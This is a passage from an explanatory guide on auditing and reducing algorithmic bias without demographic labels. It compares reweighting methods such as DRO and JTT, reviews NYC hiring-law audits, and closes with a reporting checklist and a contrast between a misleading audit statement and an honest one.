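The researchers used these answers to simulate users joining and leaving over time. DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with a slight decline for Standard American English. The ratings came from real people, but nobody left a real service. The participants were retyping other people's tweets, so their answers may differ from those of people who use the dialect themselves. Their comments suggest that they valued suggestions for slang more than for common words.

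### Reweighting regions that a second model can find

DRO can raise the weight of any individual with a high loss, including one with a wrong label. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, limited it to recognisable kinds of people. Their method trains two models in turn. The first makes predictions. The second sees each person's characteristics and true outcome, and learns to give high scores where the first model does badly. Each person's weight in the next round is

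weight = 1 + (person's score) / (average score).

If the second model gives two people a score of 0.9 and eight people a score of 0.1, the average score is 0.26. Each person's weight is their score divided by this average, plus 1, which gives about 4.5 for the first two people and 1.4 for the other eight. Adding 1 keeps everyone in the training.

The second model is deliberately simple, and a linear one worked best in the paper's tests. It can learn to raise the weight of people in the South who repaid, but it usually can't single out one mislabelled person in the North whose neighbours the first model predicts well.

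Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets: census records with incomes (Adult), law students' results (LSAC) and records of whether defendants reoffended (COMPAS). The table gives the AUC for the worst-served group (higher is better). The last method uses true sex and race labels in training to reduce gaps in false-positive rates.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | Adversarial reweighting | Gap reduction with labels |
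|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.835 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.645 |

The gains over ordinary training were small, and on COMPAS the method did slightly worse. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the COMPAS outcomes are noisy and that the other fields are less predictive of race. A linear model identified race correctly for 61% of people in COMPAS, compared with 90% in Adult and 94% in LSAC. The Adult and LSAC figures overstate the difference, because most people in those datasets are white and always guessing "white" would usually be correct. Still, if nothing in the data is related to the group, the second model cannot find it.

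### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler method, usually called JTT. The developer trains an ordinary model, stops early, and lists the training examples the model gets wrong, then trains a second model with those examples repeated many times. A model that has trained only briefly tends to rely on easy shortcuts, so the examples it gets wrong are often those where the shortcut fails.

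One test used pictures of birds that usually, but not always, appeared against a matching background of water or land. Another involved classifying celebrities as blond or not, with few blond men in the data. The third was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "not" are a misleading clue. The fourth was to detect toxic online comments, where mentions of groups such as Muslims are a misleading clue. The table shows accuracy for the worst group. Group DRO uses the group label of every training example to minimise the loss of the worst group.

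| Method | Birds | Blond hair | Sentences | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Worst-fraction DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. It also reduced overall accuracy, from 95.6% to 88.0% in the test on blond hair.

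The list of errors is a crude way of finding a group. Blond men made up 0.9% of the training pictures and 9.4% of the errors, so more than 90% of the pictures that JTT repeated showed someone else. This seems to matter little, because the list included 95% of the blond men. In the bird test, Liu and colleagues replaced each listed picture with a random one from the same group, and accuracy for the worst group fell by less than a point. Keeping the list fixed for longer mattered more, as accuracy was 77.1% when they updated it every 10 rounds of training and 88.6% when they updated it every 50. Worst-fraction DRO constantly changes which examples it emphasises, which may explain why it did worse.

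These tests are only loosely about fairness. A group such as "blond men" combines a characteristic with an outcome, and the method works because the model wrongly relies on the characteristic to predict the outcome. A lender's model may disadvantage people for other reasons.

Developers should also first try training on data in which every outcome is equally common, which is much simpler and requires no group labels. Liu and colleagues found that balancing the number of toxic and harmless comments did about as well as group DRO in that test. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites similar findings for training sets balanced by outcome.

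### Results on newer benchmarks

Researchers still use these methods for comparison. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) tests JTT and four other established methods on medical images. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) offers a more useful comparison for lenders and employers because it uses tables of records. The results below are averages over five datasets, including income, bank marketing and credit default data. XGBoost is a popular method that combines many decision trees, and KL-DRO limits the reweighting with a different measure of distance.

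| Method | Mean score | Worst-group score | Datasets where the worst group did better than with the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 | – |
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 | 4 of 5 |
| Worst-fraction DRO | 69.1 | 45.6 | 3 of 5 |
| Chi-square DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 | 4 of 5 |
| KL-DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 | 2 of 5 |
| JTT | 69.7 | 47.2 | 4 of 5 |

Chi-square DRO, the oldest of these fairness methods, did best for the worst group. But it beat the ordinary network by 3.2 points and XGBoost by only 1.8, and XGBoost had a higher mean score with no fairness correction. JTT gained 2.5 points here, compared with 5 to 34 points on images and text.

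Results also varied widely between datasets. On the bank data, all four robust methods scored 2 to 4 points lower than the ordinary network for the worst group. KL-DRO raised the worst-group score from 50.1 to 59.7 on one dataset and lowered it from 28.5 to 19.4 on another. An organisation without group labels would not know whether the method had raised or lowered its own model's worst-group score.

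### Outliers and wrong outcomes

Zhai and colleagues used the COMPAS data to show how much outliers affect DRO. DRO did worse than ordinary training, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. After they removed the 1,000 of 5,049 records that an ordinary model fit worst, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then reversed 20% of the remaining outcomes, DRO became inaccurate and unstable again, while ordinary training did only slightly worse.

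Adversarial reweighting is somewhat less sensitive to wrong outcomes than DRO. Lahoti and colleagues reversed a growing share of outcomes in the Adult data, with DRO set to protect groups that make up at least 20% of the data. Both methods got worse as the noise increased, but they did about equally well until 20% of the outcomes were wrong, after which DRO deteriorated sharply.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, ignores a small share of the highest losses at each step and applies DRO to the rest. If that share were a tenth, DORO would drop the 1.4 from the ten losses, and the two highest remaining losses would average 0.70. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The figures for blond hair cannot be compared with Liu and colleagues' because the two studies defined groups differently.

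| Method | COMPAS | Blond hair | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| Worst-fraction DRO | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| The same, ignoring outliers | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| The same, ignoring outliers | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Ignoring outliers helped in every case, though on COMPAS it beat ordinary training by less than half a point. However, the highest losses, which the method ignores, may belong to the people who most need protection. In the photographs, ignoring 0.5% of the data worked best, but the smallest group made up about 0.8%, so the method could have ignored more than half of that group. The improved accuracy suggests that it mostly did not, but an organisation without labels could not check this.

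*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that nobody has proved that the algorithm converges on a solution, and that it can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a smoother form of DRO. *LiLAW* (2025) learns each example's weight during training to cope with wrong labels, and reports better results across subgroups defined by sex, race and age.

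### Choosing the settings

Most of the good results above still depended on group labels, because the researchers usually chose each method's settings, such as *a* in DRO or the number of repetitions in JTT, to maximize worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the settings by average accuracy, which needs no group labels.

| Method | Birds: settings chosen with group labels | Without | Blond hair: settings chosen with group labels | Without |
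|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-fraction DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without labels, both methods performed worse on the worst-served group than the ordinary model in the earlier table, which Liu and colleagues had also tuned with labels.

When training stops also matters. In Zhai and colleagues' test on blond hair, the worst group's accuracy under worst-fraction DRO varied between rounds of training with a standard deviation of 21 points, so stopping at the wrong time could produce a much worse model. They tried several ways of choosing a model without labels, such as picking the one with the lowest loss on the worst fraction, and found none satisfactory.

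One option is to collect a few labels. In the bird test, JTT reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation pictures, but 76.0% with half as many. In the blond-hair test, 993 labelled pictures were enough. An organisation that can label 1,000 people can also use those labels to measure the disparity directly, so its situation is closer to having partial labels than to having none.

The evidence that adversarial reweighting works without labels is stronger, because Lahoti and colleagues chose its settings by overall AUC and used the group labels only to evaluate the results. Its gains were smaller, but an organisation without labels could have obtained them.

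### Who is in the worst fraction

The people with the highest losses may have little in common except that the model is wrong about them. Wang and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that the "least advantaged group" in a classification task may consist mostly of misclassified people, in which case helping them does nothing for communities that are actually disadvantaged.

The worked table shows this if we count each error as a loss of 1 and each correct decision as 0. The model is wrong about 50 of the 200 applicants. Each group makes up half of the applicants, so a lender that knew this would set a to 0.5. The worst half contains all 50 errors and has an error rate of 50%, but the true rates are 22% in group A and 28% in group B. Training on the worst half would focus almost as much on the 22 errors in group A as on the 28 in group B.

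DRO's cap is most accurate when people within a group have similar losses and the groups differ from each other. This pattern is more plausible for a speech recogniser, which may fail on nearly everyone with a certain accent, than for a credit model. Hashimoto and colleagues called their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions.

A group can also have high losses because its outcomes are hard to predict. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, therefore measure how much of the possible improvement each group receives:

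relative improvement = (baseline loss − actual loss) / (baseline loss − best possible loss for the group).

The baseline can be a model that predicts the average for everyone. If a group's loss is 1.0 with the baseline, 0.6 with the best model for that group alone and 0.8 with the shared model, the shared model gives the group half of the possible improvement.

In one example, the task was to predict workers' incomes in North Dakota from age. The potential improvement over the baseline was about ten times larger for non-white workers than for white workers. Minimising the largest gap between any group's loss and its best possible loss gave non-white workers 82% of their potential improvement and white workers −74%, so white workers did worse than under the baseline. Maximising the smallest share of potential improvement that any group received gave each group 57%. This criterion needs group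 labels, so it can't replace DRO where there are none, but the example shows that focusing on the largest losses can harm a group whose losses are small.

### A better worst group can mean a wider gap

Even if a method finds the right people, helping the worst-served group is a different goal from treating groups equally. Suppose the lender retrains its model and gets these results.

| | Group A before | Group B before | Group A after | Group B after |
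|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 64 of 80 | 36 of 60 | 76 of 80 | 36 of 60 |
| Would-be defaulters approved | 6 of 20 | 4 of 40 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 72% | 92% | 76% |
| Approval rate | 70% | 40% | 80% | 36% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 72% to 76%, but the gap in approval rates grows from 30 points to 44 and the gap in true-positive rates from 20 points to 35. The model is more accurate for group B only because it now refuses the four people who would have defaulted, and it approves no additional good borrowers in that group.

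On two of the three datasets in Lahoti and colleagues' tests, the method that reduced gaps in false-positive rates gave the worst-served group a lower AUC than ordinary training did.

Which goal is better depends on the use. A hospital that improves a diagnostic tool for every group, but for some more than others, has harmed nobody, and making the tool less accurate for the best-served patients would be a poor way to close the gap. Loans and jobs are different because people compete for them and the law often compares how often each group receives them. A lender that uses DRO or a similar method can truthfully report that it trained the model to reduce its largest errors, but to claim that the approval gap between two groups has narrowed, it needs to know, or credibly estimate, who belongs to each group.

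## Reporting an audit and judging one

People who rely on an audit usually see only its report, which often leaves out information they need to judge the audit. The best-studied collection of audit reports comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results by race and sex. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 of these audits.

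Their main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group (57% for group B in the worked table). US regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, although the New York law sets no minimum.

Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 50 applicants have no recorded race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 20% (20 of 100) to 70% (70 of 100). Using this reasoning, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 80%. That calculation makes the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. When they assumed that these people had the same racial mix as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

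Some audits revealed little about the tools' real effects. One used a random-number function to invent applicants' scores. The law lets employers rely on data pooled from other companies, and lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

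Published audits may also be unusually favourable. *Null Compliance* (2024) found reports from only 18 of 391 employers. A missing report does not prove a violation, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

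### Why every rate needs a baseline

Tomar's study, first released in June 2025 and since revised, tested how missing labels affect an audit's recommendation. It used four prediction tasks based on US census surveys, such as income and employment. In each audit, a fixed rule chose among an ordinary model and four corrected ones. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the training and correction steps, but kept them to evaluate and choose among the models.

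When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, the recommended model changed in 53.8% of comparisons. Hiding labels changed it in 37.3%, so that result alone doesn't show that missing labels make audits unreliable.

The two figures are not quite comparable because the reruns also drew different samples of people, while the missing-label comparisons kept the same people. A baseline that kept the same people would be lower. The study therefore shows only that hiding labels changed the recommendation less often than rerunning the whole audit did.

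With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, which is above the baseline. However, two of the corrections need labels, and without them they produce the same model as ordinary training. The selection rule broke these ties alphabetically, so many of the changes only replaced one name with another for the same model. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

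Tomar always had the true labels for evaluation, but a lender that has never recorded race would not, so these results do not show that an auditor can do an audit without labels. The study also simulated which labels were missing, and real people may withhold theirs for reasons the simulation left out.

### Levelling down

One of the corrections, Hardt and colleagues' method of separate cut-offs for each group, narrowed the equalised-odds gap between groups defined by both race and sex by 8.7 points on average. It also lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off group. This is levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

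A lender could do the same in the worked table by raising group A's cut-off until the model approves only 48 of its 80 good borrowers and 2 of its 20 would-be defaulters. Both groups would then have a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so the model would satisfy equalised odds. But 16 good borrowers in group A would lose their loans, and nobody in group B would gain one. The model's accuracy for group A would fall from 78% to 66%, and group A would replace group B as the worst-served group.

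The size of the loss depends on the measure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of would-be defaulters whom the model refuses. For group A, it would be 75% both before and after the change. In Tomar's study, the correction was designed for high balanced accuracy, while the other models were designed for ordinary accuracy. Measured by balanced accuracy, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off group. Much of the 13.3-point loss therefore came from this difference in design.

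The correction also appeared to harm smaller groups. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a race or sex gap by at least a point, it widened the gap between combined groups or lowered accuracy for the worst-off one, compared with a baseline of 55.0% from rerunning ordinary models. But an auditor who rejected any model that lost more than a point of accuracy would have rejected nearly all of these cases. Among the rest, the rate was 61.7%, and its confidence interval (53.5% to 70.1%) includes the baseline.

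### Nine things to disclose

Tomar proposes that every audit report include nine items.

| What the report should state | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Every model and correction that the auditor compared | Mistaking a change in the list for a change in the results |
| 2. The selection rule, including how much accuracy it may give up and how it breaks ties | Trusting a recommendation without knowing its basis |
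| 3. Which candidates make identical predictions | Mistaking a new name for a new model |
| 4. How often the result changes in reruns with all labels | Blaming missing labels for ordinary variation |
| 5. How many people have labels | Taking the coverage on trust |
| 6. Whether some groups lack labels more often | Assuming that the gaps in the data affect everyone equally |
| 7. Disparities between combined groups, such as Black women and white men | Overlooking harm that separate figures for race and sex hide |
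| 8. The lowest accuracy of any group, next to overall accuracy | Mistaking levelling down for harm to one group |
| 9. Which group is worst off, and how often this changes | Assuming that it is always the same group |

The ninth item also needs a baseline. In the cases where the separate cut-offs reduced worst-group accuracy, the worst-off group changed 73.4% of the time. Rerunning the ordinary model with another seed changed the worst-off group 58.4% of the time, so only about 15 points are due to the correction.

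Tomar argues that the standard is inexpensive to meet because it requires no demographic data that an organisation does not already hold. This holds for organisations with enough true labels, but a lender that has only BISG estimates cannot provide the fourth item and can only estimate the last three. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with regulators or other readers.

### How to get a favourable result

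An organisation that wants to report a small disparity can often do so without falsifying anything. Random errors in the proxy's labels shrink the measured gap, so the organisation can choose the least accurate proxy. The choice of estimator and cut-off also affects the gap, as the two-cell example showed.

The choice of population can matter even more. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained 61,440 models to predict who had public health insurance and evaluated each in 28 ways. They varied whether to compare white people with everyone else or each racial group separately, whether to leave out certain groups, and whether to test on everyone or only on a subset, such as US citizens or Los Angeles residents. For 94.5% of the models, the equalised-odds gap, which can range from 0 to 100 points, varied by at least 90 points across evaluations. Very small groups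 probably explain much of this variation, because a group of three or four people can easily have an error rate of 0% or 100%.

The organisation can also choose the metric. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) used 12 fairness metrics to compare a model's predictions of health-care use across racial groups. Eight suggested bias against Black people and four against white people.

Organisations can misuse even a standard correction for multiple testing. In the same data, the racial gap in true-positive rates was 12.1 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After Meding and Hagendorff corrected for testing all 134 yes-or-no characteristics, the interval included zero. This correction is appropriate when someone searches all 134 characteristics for a gap. But an organisation could add irrelevant characteristics to its audit until a real racial gap was no longer statistically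 significant.

The best protection is for the auditor to write down the groups, population, metric and estimator before seeing any results, and to explain any later change. Simson and colleagues also recommend a multiverse analysis, which repeats the audit with every reasonable combination of choices and reports the whole range of results.

These steps do not help if the company controls the evidence. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues showed in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) that a company that picks its own audit sample can make a failing model look compliant. They advise auditors to control the sampling, ask for large samples and keep access to the full data. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), an auditor who can only query the model through the company's interface cannot conclude that the system is fair, because the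 company may give real applicants different answers. The auditor needs an outside source for comparison, such as decisions that applicants have received. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that can withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

### "No disparity detected" and "no disparity"

An audit can miss a real disparity because it covers too few people. Suppose an audit has true labels for 4,000 applicants, of whom 200 belong to a minority, and the true approval rates are 70% for the majority and 65% for the minority. The standard error of the measured gap is

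√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 3,800) = 3.45 points.

The gap is significant at the usual 5% level only if it measures at least 1.96 × 3.45 = 6.8 points. The chance of this when the true gap is 5 points is

P(Z > 1.96 − 5 / 3.45) = P(Z > 0.51) ≈ 30%,

where Z is a standard normal variable. About seven in ten such audits would therefore report no significant disparity. If errors in estimated labels shrank the expected gap to 3 points, the chance of detecting it would fall to about 14%.

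To show that a disparity is small, the auditor should decide beforehand what size of gap would matter, such as 5 points, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. The audit of 4,000 people could not pass this test, because its margin of error would be 6.8 points even if the measured gap were zero. The auditor can report that the audit found no significant gap and had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 10 points.

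### A checklist

Someone who has to sign an audit, or decide whether to believe one, can ask these questions in order:

1. Where did the group labels come from? The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) require auditors who infer labels to name the method and justify it.
2. Whom does the audit cover, and whom does it leave out? The report should count people with no label, people below a probability cut-off and people in groups that were too small to report. It should also say whether the data come from this organisation's own decisions.
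3. Did the auditor check the proxy on this population? Accuracy among the general public is not enough.
4. Which estimator did the auditor use, and what has to be true for it to be right?
5. What is the confidence interval, or what are the bounds? An ordinary confidence interval covers chance variation but not errors in the labels.
6. How much does the result change with another reasonable proxy, cut-off, population or metric?
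7. How many people are in the smallest group, and how large a gap could the audit have detected there?
8. Did the auditor check intersections? If a model approves 80% of Black men and white women but 40% of Black women and white men, and the four groups are equal in size, the approval rate is 60% for each race and each sex.
9. What did the auditor measure again after the correction? The report should give each group's approval and error rates before and after, using people whose data played no part in the correction, so that readers can see whether anyone gained.

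### A misleading statement and its repair

Suppose the lender in the two-cell example corrects its model and then audits 1,000 new applicants. It publishes this invented statement:

> An independent audit has confirmed that our credit model is free from racial bias. The auditor found no difference between the approval rates of Black and white applicants.

A more honest version would read:

> We do not know our applicants' race, so the auditor estimated it from census figures for the two areas where they live. The audit covered 1,000 applicants and left out 90 whose addresses we could not match. We have not checked the estimates against self-reported race. Our correction raised the approval rate in one area from 54% to 68%, the same as in the other. The estimated gap between white and Black applicants is now 0 points, with a margin of error of 4 points. This estimate is reliable only if we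 approve Black and white applicants from the same area equally often, which we have not been able to test. Without that assumption, the gap in this sample could be anything from 37 points in favour of white applicants to 29 points in favour of Black applicants, provided the census figures fit our applicants. We chose this method before seeing the results. We did not compare error rates, other racial groups, or men and women within each group.

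Both statements could describe the same audit. Readers of the second can see that the lender has equalised two areas, not two races, and that it needs a sample of applicants whose race it knows.

### Which method supports which claim

| Situation | Suitable methods | Main assumption | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another body holds everyone's labels | Link the records and return totals, or compute under encryption | The records match correctly and the inputs are genuine | "The gap among these people was X points" |
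| A random sample of people can be asked | Survey them and follow up those who do not reply | People who reply resemble those who do not | "The gap is X points, with this margin of error" |
| Only volunteers have given labels | Reweight by decision | Among people with the same decision, both groups are equally likely to reply | "The gap is X points if this holds" |
| A few people have given labels, and names and addresses are available for the rest | Check the proxy and covariances on the labelled people, then use the estimator that fits | The labelled people reveal the direction of the errors for everyone else | "The gap is probably between X and Y points" |
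| Only names and addresses are available | Weighted estimator, regression estimator or BIRDiE | The assumption specific to that estimator | "The gap is X points if this holds" |
| Only names and addresses are available, and no estimator's assumption is credible | Bounds | The race probabilities are accurate | "The gap is somewhere between X and Y points" |
| Nobody has labels, but the auditor can query the model | Paired inputs | The two versions differ only in the signal of group membership | "Changing the name changes X% of decisions", but nothing about the gap among real applicants |
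| Nobody has users' labels, but volunteers can test the system | A test set with self-reported labels | Volunteers and test conditions resemble real use | "Error rates differ by X points among these volunteers" |
| There are no labels and no usable proxy | Clustering, DRO or adversarial reweighting | The badly served group shares visible characteristics or has high losses | "We found these badly treated clusters" or "We trained the model to reduce its largest errors" |
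| The organisation corrected the model with estimated labels | Test the old and new models on a separate sample with true labels | The sample represents the people the model will judge | "The gap fell from X to Y points" |
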